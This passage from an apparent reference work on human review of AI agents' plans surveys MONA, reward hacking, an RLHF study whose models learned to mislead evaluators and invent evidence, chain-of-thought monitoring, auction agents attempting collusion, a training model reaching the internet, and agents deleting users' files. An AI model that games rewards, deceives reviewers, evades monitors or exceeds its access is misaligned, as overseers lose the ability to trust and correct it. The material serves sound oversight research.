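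Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the same grid with a more realistic kind of approval. He first read the final results from data that Farquhar and colleagues released for a version with a small neural network. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent hacked in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%. This confirms the published contrast but isn't an independent replication, since Heath didn't repeat those training runs.

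Heath then replaced the near-perfect approval with approval from simple models that had learned from recorded moves to predict intended behaviour and hacking. The best of these agents never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. He also trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. The result shows that his training setup ran, but it doesn't show whether learned approval would prevent hacking in an agent that could do the task.

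### When the approval contains the outcome

Multi-step hacking can return when an overseer bases approval on what an action leads to rather than on a prediction. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan experiment. A frozen copy of the model, which no longer learned, completed the second step, and the result served as the approval for the first. The agent learned to write its first step in a way that led the frozen copy to use the forbidden information.

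The invented numbers for the ticket agent show why. Suppose that after the agent writes its checks, a frozen copy of it works through the backlog, and the managers add the copy's pass rate to their rating. If the copy does as well as the agent would, the easy checks get 0.7 + 1.0 = 1.7 and the thorough ones get 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, the same totals as in ordinary training. The agent still looks only one step ahead, but that step's score now includes the flawed later reward.

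Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer imagines finishing the task personally and judges whether the action would help.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on.
3. The overseer asks a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task, perhaps in a simulator, and uses the result.
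5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer uses the result.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

They expect the second option, where the overseer only has to judge the plan, to be right in many cases. The first is more restrictive because the overseer has to be able to carry out the whole plan, which is usually harder than judging it. The third can already go wrong, because traders in a prediction market might notice that an agent has set up a trick and correctly predict a high reward without explaining why. The overseer would then approve the trick without understanding it.

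Filan concluded from cases like this that the danger arises when an overseer foresees that the reward will be high but not how the agent will get it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high reward gives no approval for the preparation, and one who foresees both the reward and the trick disapproves of it. Lindner agreed, though he thought the dangerous case was less common than the other two. It seems plausible for the ticket managers, who could easily predict that the 14-day rule will shrink the backlog but miss that it does so by dropping people.

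The overseer's imagination can cause the same problem. Filan described an example from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who criticized myopic training in 2020. In it, an agent writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer imagines the finished book selling well and approves, without realizing that it will sell because it is effective propaganda. Lindner accepted that such a strategy could earn the highest possible score under MONA, but said training is unlikely to find it because each early step would have to look good to the overseer for some other reason.

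When a company uses managers' approvals of plans to train its agents, giving those managers more information about results isn't always safer. "This plan will close 3,000 tickets" forecasts the flawed measure, but managers can judge "This plan will archive 200 tickets where the customer wrote last" without trusting that measure, because it describes the action itself.

### The error that remains

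In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say the method exchanges multi-step reward hacking for single-step reward hacking. They call this progress because they assume people can evaluate one action more easily than a long series of actions. They also assume single-step hacks are usually less dangerous, partly because developers can choose steps small enough to limit what each one can do. They acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to make its plan seem as good as possible to the overseer.

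Some of the error has therefore moved, because the agent can now exploit a flawed judgement of each step instead of a flawed final measure. But the total error can still be smaller. In the test-writing experiment, the programs did better on held-out tests, which neither the model nor the rater could influence. The fourth premise of the relocation argument, that the error is no smaller afterwards, was therefore false in that experiment.

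The comparison was favourable to approval, however, because approval replaced a measure that the ordinary model was exploiting. The MONA model also improved on its starting point, but the researchers had lowered that starting point with their "bad programmer" prompt.

A reader of the blog post asked whether an agent would learn actions that look good to the judges but accomplish nothing. Someone replied with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. If the overseer carelessly approves a click on "Menu", the agent's next step should be to go back, and the overseer is unlikely to make the same mistake twice in a row. The agent would be a little inefficient but still useful. This works for errors that someone can notice and undo at the next step, but it helps less with a neglected customer, because the customer may have given up by the time anyone looks.

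Another reader argued that people are easier to mislead about the result of a task that takes weeks than about a single step of it. That seems right when the steps are small, but a company can easily lose this advantage by approving more at once. If the ticket agent puts the easy checks and the archiving into one plan, a single step contains the whole trick. Seeing both parts together gives the managers a better chance of noticing the connection, but training on their ratings would now reward the agent for hiding it.

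Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. Lindner gave Filan a slightly different rule, which is to choose the largest step in which the model can't do catastrophic harm or set up something that people can't reverse. For a very capable system, that step might have to be quite short, and nobody knows how short.

### The cost in performance

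A MONA agent will almost always earn less measured reward than an ordinarily trained agent, because it doesn't maximize the total. That doesn't matter if the extra reward would have come from hacking, but it is a loss if the agent gives up a good strategy that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues think AlphaGo would probably not have learned move 37 under MONA.

Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure. Lee Sedol thought about the move for a long time, and commentators found it unusual but soon seemed to see some sense in it. Lindner agreed that a team of experts who debated the move might have approved it. Filan suggested measuring the loss in performance by training a Go program with MONA on a strong amateur's judgement and seeing how much better than the amateur it becomes.

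Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the MONA agent earns at least as much measured reward as the expert. It may earn more, because it can pick a better action than the expert would have thought of. Lindner compared this to advising students, where he often recognizes an excellent research proposal that he wouldn't have come up with. But the proof assumes that the overseer's forecasts are correct, and under the relocation argument, that assumption is false.

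Good approval is also expensive, because MONA needs a person, or a model that imitates one, to judge every step in training. Lindner guessed that this would cost more than the simpler training saves.

The experiments don't show how large these drawbacks would be for a working product. Lindner said realistic demonstrations were the main thing the team had hoped for and didn't achieve. The team began with more complex coding tasks, but the agents of the time didn't try enough sensible strategies to learn from. In another experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to collude. The agents sometimes tried to collude, for example by using their opening bids to encode how much they could pay, but they always returned to normal bidding. The result was inconclusive because there was no lasting hack for MONA to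 prevent.

Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They advised better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures are unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. They warned that training an agent against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the failures that survive are the ones the monitor can't detect.

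## Do agents learn to write plans that only look acceptable?

Training an agent on approvals gives it a reason to make its plans look good, even under MONA, which rewards the agent for one step at a time. But we can't infer from this incentive whether real agents learn to hide faults, or how much worse the hiding gets with training.

A direct test would be fairly easy to design. A company would collect an agent's plans for a few hundred backlogs, have managers approve or reject them, and check every plan against the ticket records. It would then train one copy of the agent on the managers' approvals and another on the results for customers. Managers would review new plans from both copies without knowing which copy wrote them. If they approved faulty plans from the first copy more often than before training, but not those from the second, the first copy would have learned to write plans that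 only look acceptable.

A search found no published test of whether agents learn to write plans that only look acceptable. *PilotRL* (2025) has some elements of such a test, since it trains agents to work from an overall plan and uses advanced language models to evaluate them during training. The paper warns that this may pass on the evaluating models' biases, but it does not count hidden defects. The evidence is therefore indirect, and most of it concerns answers, computer programs or railways rather than agents' plans.

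### Training on a stand-in for human approval

The best-known experiment is from 2024 and used models that are now old and small, with 7 billion parameters each. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on a stand-in for human approval and then measured how well real people could spot wrong answers. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings.)

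The model had two tasks. In the reading task, it had to choose between two answers to a question about a long story or article and argue for its choice. In the programming task, it had to write a short Python program.

Having people rate every answer during training would have cost too much, so Wen and colleagues used cheaper substitutes. For the reading task, they tried one reward model trained to imitate people's judgements on that task and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. In a pilot study, people checking programs had mostly written a couple of simple tests, so this reward imitated them reasonably well.

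They then hired 35 people for the reading task and 10 computing or engineering students for the programming task. The evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. They earned more when they were right, and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they accepted |
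|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved. The last column shows how the catch rate changed for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, it fell from 59% to 35%. Each question had only two possible answers, so the evaluators' overall error rate in that row after training was worse than random guessing.

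The evaluators who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, so they weren't trying less hard. But the trained model's wrong programs often passed all of those tests, even though the model had never seen them. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so the evaluators had to rely more on their tests. In one case, only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, but it passed just 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program.

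On the reading task, both the untrained and trained versions of the model invented evidence. The untrained model sometimes invented irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model argued more consistently, and in one answer it invented economic statistics that convinced the evaluator.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training itself, made wrong answers more convincing.

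### Missing pages

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found problems in its code. They describe the problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR.

During training, the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens (short pieces of text), although the stories averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and judged that in about 87% of cases the shortened one didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model being trained therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer. The reward model saw none of the story, so it couldn't tell whether an answer was right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the original code, the model ended up choosing the same letter, A or B, about 98%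 of the time.

The programming task had milder versions of the same fault. The code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense programs, which would partly explain why people found them hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward. They gave the model and the reward model the full stories and used a newer model that could handle the length. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the earlier pattern of reward rising as accuracy fell did not recur. Some of the difference must therefore come from the newer model or their other changes.

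They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain models in the other two settings. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has happened in real products that companies trained on users' reactions. They object that this experiment provides little evidence of how strong the effect is in normal training.

Wen and colleagues replied in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argued that many companies can't afford to train on long texts and would also shorten them. They withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate a person without time to check a long article. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended, though they accept that the line between intended and unintended is debatable.

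For plan review, this disagreement is more useful than the original percentages. Managers who read "archive tickets inactive for 14 days" without seeing the ticket records are much like the reward model that never saw the story, and an agent without access to those records is like the model that had only the first page. Training that agent on those managers' approvals could teach it to sound convincing but could hardly teach it to find the waiting customers. If the managers and the agent could both see the records, the same training might well teach the agent to do the job. The repeat experiment supports that only indirectly, because nobody checked whether the improved model's remaining mistakes were also harder for people to spot.

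### Redrafting without any training

A plan review gate doesn't train the agent, but it often leads to plans being redrafted. One small study suggests that redrafting alone may make people trust a planner more without helping them judge its plans.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 people to accept or reject plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Each person saw two plans from each of four planners. The first planner was a conventional search program that was always right. The other three used GPT-4o, and the researchers arranged for half of their plans to be wrong. One gave only the plan, another added an explanation, and the third let the participant choose which of two lines to revise from, then had GPT-4o rewrite the rest.

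| Planner | Plans judged correctly | Trust afterwards (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plan only | 76% | 3.85 |
| GPT-4o, with a redraft | 69% | 4.45 |

Neither difference was statistically significant, so both could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues call the study preliminary and suggest that people may have read the new version less critically because they assumed the planner would correct itself. The higher trust may also reflect when participants gave their final rating. In the plan-only condition, they had just learned whether the plan was right, and half the plans were wrong, whereas in the redraft condition they had just seen a revised plan.

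With explanations, people judged 88% of plans correctly, a statistically significant improvement. But the researchers wrote the explanations, and each one stated whether the plan was right and, if it was wrong, what the error was. An agent that has not detected an error in its plan can't write such an explanation, and an agent that is trying to get its plan approved might leave the error out.

No model learned anything during the study, so if the effect of redrafting is real, it doesn't require training on approvals. It could happen because a manager sends back the 14-day rule with a comment, sees that the new plan deals with the comment, and skims the rest. In the redrafting model earlier in this reference, managers read later drafts as carefully as the first. If they instead catch 80% of faulty first drafts but only 70% of faulty redrafts, 30% of faulty redrafts pass rather than 20%.

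However, GPT-4o may already have learned what people find trustworthy during earlier training. Chen and colleagues point out that developers tune most language models on human feedback.

### Reading the reasoning without grading it

Developers face a similar problem with a model's *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. People and other models monitor this reasoning to check what the model is doing, but training the model against such monitoring can make the reasoning less informative.

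On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, summarized in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the guidelines, automated graders, the models that score an agent's work, should not be given its chain of thought. This is meant to stop models from learning to evade monitors that read it. The graders should still penalize attempts to cheat, but they have to detect them from what the model does.

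OpenAI uses other models to check a model's reasoning during training, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Probes look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the full record and decide whether a person needs to step in. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration mistake. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later.

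OpenAI also relies on monitoring after training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company monitors its most advanced models in most settings where people use them. The company also tests how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

OpenAI in effect accepts that using approval as a reward only moves specification error, but it still expects to learn something by reading the model's reasoning. If graders scored the reasoning, training would favour reasoning that looks good to them. A monitor that only raises an alarm puts little or no such pressure on the model. Developers can still create some if they keep changing the training until the alarms stop, because this also selects for models that the monitor doesn't catch. That selection is weaker because developers make only a few such changes, whereas a grader scores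 a huge number of answers.

OpenAI accidentally broke its own rule by letting graders see the reasoning in some of the training for several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear sign that this made the reasoning less useful to monitors, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make reasoning less useful. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reviewed the evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. A limited amount of training on text that people rely on therefore doesn't necessarily make that text less useful, or at least not noticeably.

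Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to keep it useful for monitoring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale the company then used didn't noticeably make models harder to monitor. But by December 2026, OpenAI was saying that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's Greek-language article *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

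The rule also doesn't protect plans, because a plan submitted for approval is normally part of the agent's output, which a grader can see and reward. To treat plans as OpenAI treats reasoning, the ticket company would have to keep the managers' approvals out of the training data and train the agent on something else, such as how many waiting customers got an answer. The managers would still read the plans and stop the bad ones.

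### Forecasts for roads and railways

Governments were approving plans on paper long before anyone used AI agents. They decide whether to build a road or railway based partly on a forecast of its cost, and learn the real cost years later.

In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl studied 258 transport projects worth US$90 billion. On average, roads cost about 20% more than forecast, and bridges and tunnels about 34% more. The researchers concluded that honest error couldn't explain such one-sided results. They thought the best explanation was "strategic misrepresentation", by which they meant lying.

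Forecasts of ridership on new railways were even further off. They were too high by 106% on average and no more accurate than forecasts from 30 years earlier, as Planetizen's *Most Public Works Forecasts Off By 100%* reports. Flyvbjerg argued that high benefits and low costs make a project "look good on paper", which helps it get approved. In *Misrepresentation drives projects*, he added that some sound projects never go ahead because they lose out to projects that are misrepresented more effectively. This would be Goodhart pressure at the approval step, even though no one trains the planners on each decision.

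Flyvbjerg's later work puts more weight on optimism. Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021) describes an argument he made with Bester that the root cause is that planners habitually underestimate problems with things like geology, market prices and complexity, even though they know such problems occur.

Choosing the lowest forecast can also produce overruns, through the optimizer's curse, even when planners are neither dishonest nor optimistic. Suppose a council has three designs for a bypass, each of which would cost $100 million. Honest engineers forecast each cost separately, with normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of $20 million. If the council picks the design with the lowest forecast, it will expect to pay about $83 million on average, and the bypass will go over budget seven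 times out of eight. One-sided errors therefore aren't proof of lying. How much of the real overrun the curse explains depends on how many projects compete and how much the forecast cost matters in the choice.

Whether a correction to the forecasts works depends on why they are too low. Suppose planners forecast $80 million for projects that cost $100 million, and the government starts adding 25% to every forecast. Optimistic planners would still write $80 million, and the corrected figure would be right. Planners who need the government to see $80 million would write $64 million, so the corrected figure would again be too low. An agent that a company keeps training on approvals is likely to behave like the second group, because training would favour whatever gets past the new correction. An agent that starts each task afresh at a gate can't learn about the correction unless someone tells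 it.

The comparison is limited because planners have careers and answer to politicians, and the officials who approve a railway may want it as much as the people who propose it. Those officials may also have left office by the time the railway has to be paid for, whereas the ticket managers can soon check who is still waiting.

### Return rates under training and at a gate

Wen and colleagues' table allows a rough estimate of the return rate when approval is a reward. For every 100 reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training on the task-specific reward, evaluators caught 59 of the wrong answers before training and 35 afterwards. At least 24 of the 59 caught faults must therefore have come back in a form that evaluators accepted, a return rate of about 41%. The same calculation gives 44% for the general reward and 26% for programming.

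These figures exclude questions that the model learned to answer correctly, where the fault disappeared, so the overall return rates would be lower. The missing story text probably made the figures higher than in a sounder experiment. The figures also cover only one point in training. Longer training could raise them, because even a small preference for hidden faults compounds from round to round, as in the ticket company's training model.

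Training the model on a flawed stand-in for approval made evaluators' review much weaker, but they still rejected between 30% and 52% of the wrong outputs.

There is no comparable estimate for gates. Chen and colleagues' study is too small to provide one, and the public works data don't show how often a rejected forecast came back in a more attractive form. As with the hard backlogs earlier, a gate's return rate can be high even if the agent learns nothing about its reviewers. But the rate shouldn't rise from month to month unless something preserves information about past approvals, such as the agent's notes or a new round of training.

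A company could watch for such a rise by checking a random sample of each month's approved plans against the ticket records and counting those with hidden defects, separately for first drafts and redrafts. If the share with defects grows among redrafts but not among first drafts, the agent may be adapting to its reviewers, or the reviewers may be getting careless with second versions. To tell these apart, the company could show some redrafts to managers who don't know they are redrafts.

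## Do people catch the errors in plans they approve?

In most of the ticket examples so far, managers catch 80% of faulty first drafts. That assumption matters a lot, because reviewers who don't notice faults will approve faulty plans even from an agent that never adapts to them. Experiments suggest that people often catch far fewer.

Much of the evidence comes from studies in which people checked finished work or answered *permission prompts*, the requests an agent sends before a single action such as running a command. These results may not carry over to plans, because people can test finished work but not a plan, and a permission prompt usually shows one command with little context.

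### Trust in sound and faulty plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how 248 people supervised an agent on six simulated everyday tasks. Most participants had some experience with language models. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old. For each task, the agent wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action, such as making a payment. The researchers chose the tasks so that three of the plans were sound and three were faulty.

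About half of the participants could edit the plans, while the rest had to accept them as written. Some people in each half could correct the agent's actions as it worked, which made four groups of about 60 people. Everyone was asked whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

He and colleagues call trust *calibrated* when someone trusts a sound plan or distrusts a faulty one. Depending on the group and the task, 3% to 27% of people had calibrated trust in the faulty plans, compared with 75% to 97% for the sound ones. Both results come from people trusting nearly every plan, so the higher figures for sound plans don't show that people judged those plans well. The table gives the trust figures for the two groups that couldn't edit.

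| Task | Quality of the agent's plan (out of 5) | People who trusted it | Quality after editing | Correct results with no human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 80–89% | 2.3–2.4 | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 79–89% | 2.9 | 78% |
| TV repair booking | 3.0 | 90–97% | 2.7–2.9 | 44% |
| Alarm | 5.0 | 94–97% | 4.3–4.8 | 95% |
| Flight booking | 5.0 | 84–87% | 4.6–4.8 | 98% |
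| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 81% | 4.6–4.7 | 6% |

On average, these two groups trusted 87% of the faulty plans and 87% of the sound ones, so their trust did not distinguish one from the other. They judged plans correctly about half the time, which is as well as someone would have done by trusting all six without reading them.

The currency plan is the clearest failure. The user wanted two exchanges, and the plan put both into one step. The agent performed only one action per step, so it always left one exchange out. The participants' tutorial had covered this rule, but at least 80% of them still trusted the plan.

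The credit card plan is a less fair test. He et al. marked it down because at least one step didn't match the action the agent needed to take, but the agent still got the right result 78% of the time. So people who trusted that plan to produce a correct outcome were mostly right, although the researchers counted them as wrong.

Trusting a plan also isn't quite the same as approving it, since someone who can correct the agent later has some reason to trust a doubtful plan. But the group that could change nothing trusted the faulty plans almost as often as the group that could correct actions (86% and 89%). The faulty plans were also for the tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so one might have expected participants to be more careful with them.

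He and colleagues think the plans misled people by looking plausible, since each had clear, orderly steps and covered most of the request. But in the small robot study described earlier, people correctly judged 76% of the plans shown without an explanation. They may have done better because they could work out where each ball would end up by following the plan line by line, while people checking the currency plan also had to remember how the software would treat a step.

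### When editing makes a plan worse

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Their edits raised the currency plan's average score from 2.0 to 2.3 in one group and 2.4 in the other. The agent then completed both exchanges in 10% of cases in one group and 13% in the other, up from none.

Most of the other plans got worse. The credit card plan barely changed, the TV repair plan lost up to 0.3 points, and the three sound plans fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Worse plans could lead the agent to make more mistakes. In the alarm task, it set the alarms correctly in 89% to 95% of cases when nobody could edit the plan, but in only 75% to 82% when people could.

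The participants deleted steps 394 times and added them 183 times, and some complained that the plans were too detailed. Their deletions may have removed details that the agent needed. A short plan is easier to read, but an instruction that looks redundant to a person may be the only place where the agent can find a date or an account number.

A plan can lose at most 4 points, so the average scores imply that editing damaged at least 8% of the sound plans. If the typical damaged plan lost only 1 point, the share was roughly a third. These figures leave out four people whom the researchers excluded because each had produced more than three low-quality plans.

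In the earlier formula, this share is *e*, the proportion of sound plans that review spoils. Suppose the ticket managers edited 1,000 plans, 200 of them faulty, and did about as well as these participants, repairing 12% of the faulty plans and spoiling 8% of the sound ones. They would remove 24 faults and add 64, leaving the company with 240 faulty plans instead of 200. The 12% figure is generous, because it is roughly the rate for the currency plan, and the other two faulty plans didn't improve on average.

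The ticket managers would probably do better than this, although being involved in a plan doesn't make someone good at improving it. The managers know their own customers, while the participants spent half an hour on invented errands for a bonus of £0.05 per good plan or correct result. A current agent could also probably make sense of an edit that confused GPT-3.5. And instead of rewriting a plan themselves, managers can send it back with a comment and let the agent work out the details.

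### Errors that don't appear in the plan

The agent got the right result with only 1.8% of low-quality plans (those that scored 1 or 2). Most low-quality plans were probably versions of the currency plan, so the figure mainly reflects a single fault, which made the agent skip an exchange. A reviewer who catches a fault like that makes the right result much more likely.

The agent succeeded with 59% of the plans that scored 3 or 4, and with 66.7% of those that scored 5, the highest score. In about half of the failures with top-scoring plans, the agent chose the right kind of action but filled in a wrong detail. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a valid action at some step. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the plan.

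The trip to Japan shows the difference most clearly. Its plan was sound, but when the agent had to choose among several suggested itineraries, it usually picked one that didn't match the request. It got the trip right 6% of the time with no human involvement and about 23% of the time when people could correct its actions. Supervising the work was more useful here than editing the plan, although most trips still went wrong.

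Supervision didn't help as much on the other tasks. Across all six tasks, people who could edit plans and correct actions got the right result 56% of the time, compared with 54% when the agent worked alone. The difference was not statistically significant, and the people who were more involved found the work more demanding.

### Reviewing finished work

Errors that don't appear in a plan have to be caught while the agent works or after it finishes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check finished code. They asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code had to pass some automatic checks, but the instructions warned that these covered only basic functions.

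The researchers controlled what the agent produced, so each person received two correct programs, two that visibly failed the checks, and two with a *silent defect*, which broke a requirement of the task but passed the checks. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

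In 65 of the 71 cases, the reviewers did more than run the required checks. In 23 cases, though, their extra checks were only general ones, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. They recognized it in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects without a targeted test.

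For example, one program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's total charges, but it ignored the refunds. Testing it with cancelled charges would not have revealed the defect, but testing it with one charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. Similarly, the ticket managers would learn much more by checking who wrote last on ten old tickets than by rereading the 14-day rule and asking the agent whether it is safe.

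Participants' confidence barely predicted whether they had found a defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked predicted it somewhat better, but only when compared with each person's usual rating. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a full point more thorough on the task where they caught the defect.

People also spent longer on the tasks where they fixed the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 on the tasks where they didn't. Some of that time presumably went into the repair, so these figures don't show that doubling review time would double the defects caught.

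More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed about 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference, so someone can be used to delegating work and still be poor at checking it.

### Feedback and recent failures

Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before they started the other three. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent, and they were more likely to recognize a defect when they saw evidence of it. Practice and suspicion may each explain some of the improvement. One participant said that failing a task made them think the questions contained traps.

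Their confidence hardly changed between the two rounds. People who have learned that they miss errors may therefore get better at checking without getting better at knowing when they have missed one.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a program had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when they had one correct program in between.

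Those 11 cases came from six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure as after one (39% and 40%), so failures had no clear lasting effect overall. If the pattern is real, ticket managers would be most alert the day after an agent made an obvious mistake and would relax again after a few good plans.

The 39% catch rate depends on which defects the researchers planted. Participants fixed one defect 75% of the time and another only 8% of the time. We also don't know whether people would do better or worse with plans. Plans may be easier to check because they are shorter than the finished work and use ordinary language, but the managers can't run a plan the way the participants could run the code.

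### Relying on an approved plan

Since many errors appear only later, plan review could do harm if people stop checking the work carefully once they have approved a plan. In the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, five of the 17 developers described treating the plan as a reliable proxy for what the agent had done, and judging the finished work partly by how good the plan had seemed.

One developer looked at the plan, raised anything they disliked, and ignored the rest, saying "I don't care what it does in between". Another found it too slow to watch and criticize every step, so they wrote a series of detailed specifications that the agent could follow "blindly".

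Reviewing the plan instead of the code saves a lot of time, because a plan is much easier to read than a large amount of unfamiliar code. This works as long as the agent follows the plan. The coding sessions discussed earlier showed that agents sometimes skip steps or edit files they were only supposed to read, and a reviewer can't tell this from the plan.

The interviews can't show how common this is. Most of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all were fairly experienced with agents. They mostly gave agents small tasks, which are safer to leave unchecked. Their habits also differed. One read and approved every line of code because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how it worked.

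The interviews also don't show that approving a plan *caused* anyone to check less, since busy developers might have skimmed the code even without a plan. The experiment by He and colleagues allows a rough test, because the agent's mistake on the trip to Japan came after a sound plan. People who could edit the plan and then correct the agent's actions got the trip right 22% of the time, compared with 23% for those who could only correct its actions, so working on the plan didn't seem to make people less careful later. But both groups had seen the plan and said whether they trusted it, so this comparison doesn't show how people would have behaved without one.

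A drop in later checking matters less when the plan review catches more faults. Suppose 100 faults are visible in both the plans and the finished work, and managers catch half of them by checking the finished work alone. If they add a plan review that catches 40 faults, 60 remain for the later check. Even if that check then catches only 30% of them, 42 faults get through instead of 50. Adding the plan review would let more faults through only if the later catch rate fell below about 17%.

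A weak plan review leaves much less room for attention to fall in the later check. In He and colleagues' study, participants in the groups that couldn't edit distrusted only 13% of the faulty plans. If the managers caught 13% of the faults at plan review, they would have to catch at least 43% of the rest afterwards to break even. If a small loss of attention lowered their later catch rate from 50% to 40%, the company would be worse off than with no plan review. Faults that arise only during the work add to the loss, because the plan review catches none of them and the later check catches fewer than before.

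### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many things can get worse at it, an effect researchers call *approval fatigue*. Most discussion of it concerns permission prompts, and a single session can include hundreds of them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, such as lost or leaked data. The rest described a demonstrated attack or a weakness that could lead to harm.

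The researchers counted user review as a contributing cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, a setting often called "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt lacked information users needed, and a few reports involved both problems. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Reading such a prompt carefully doesn't help much, though a prompt that showed the effect on files might.

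Zhong and colleagues argue that people turn prompts off because they are tired of answering them. That seems likely, but people may also do it to save time or because they trust the agent. One user turned off a protection against deleting files so that an agent could remove some duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. This user had a specific reason to turn the protection off, and perhaps the mistake was leaving it off afterward.

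We also can't tell from the reports how often prompts fail, because people post about an agent that wiped their drive but rarely about a prompt they read and rejected. And in most of the 80 reports, the problem may have been that nobody was asked, rather than that someone read a request and missed the danger.

However, people do miss the danger when asked for approval. Salerno and colleagues report that a person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions in Yan's experiment. They advise companies not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because those approvals may only reflect fatigue. This matters even more if a company trains its agent on approvals, since a "yes" given out of fatigue would count as much as a considered one.

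### When more approvals make an agent less safe

If reviewers tire, asking them about more actions can increase the number of dangerous ones that get through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this for a coding agent. A program gives each of the agent's actions a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones run, and sends the rest to a human reviewer.

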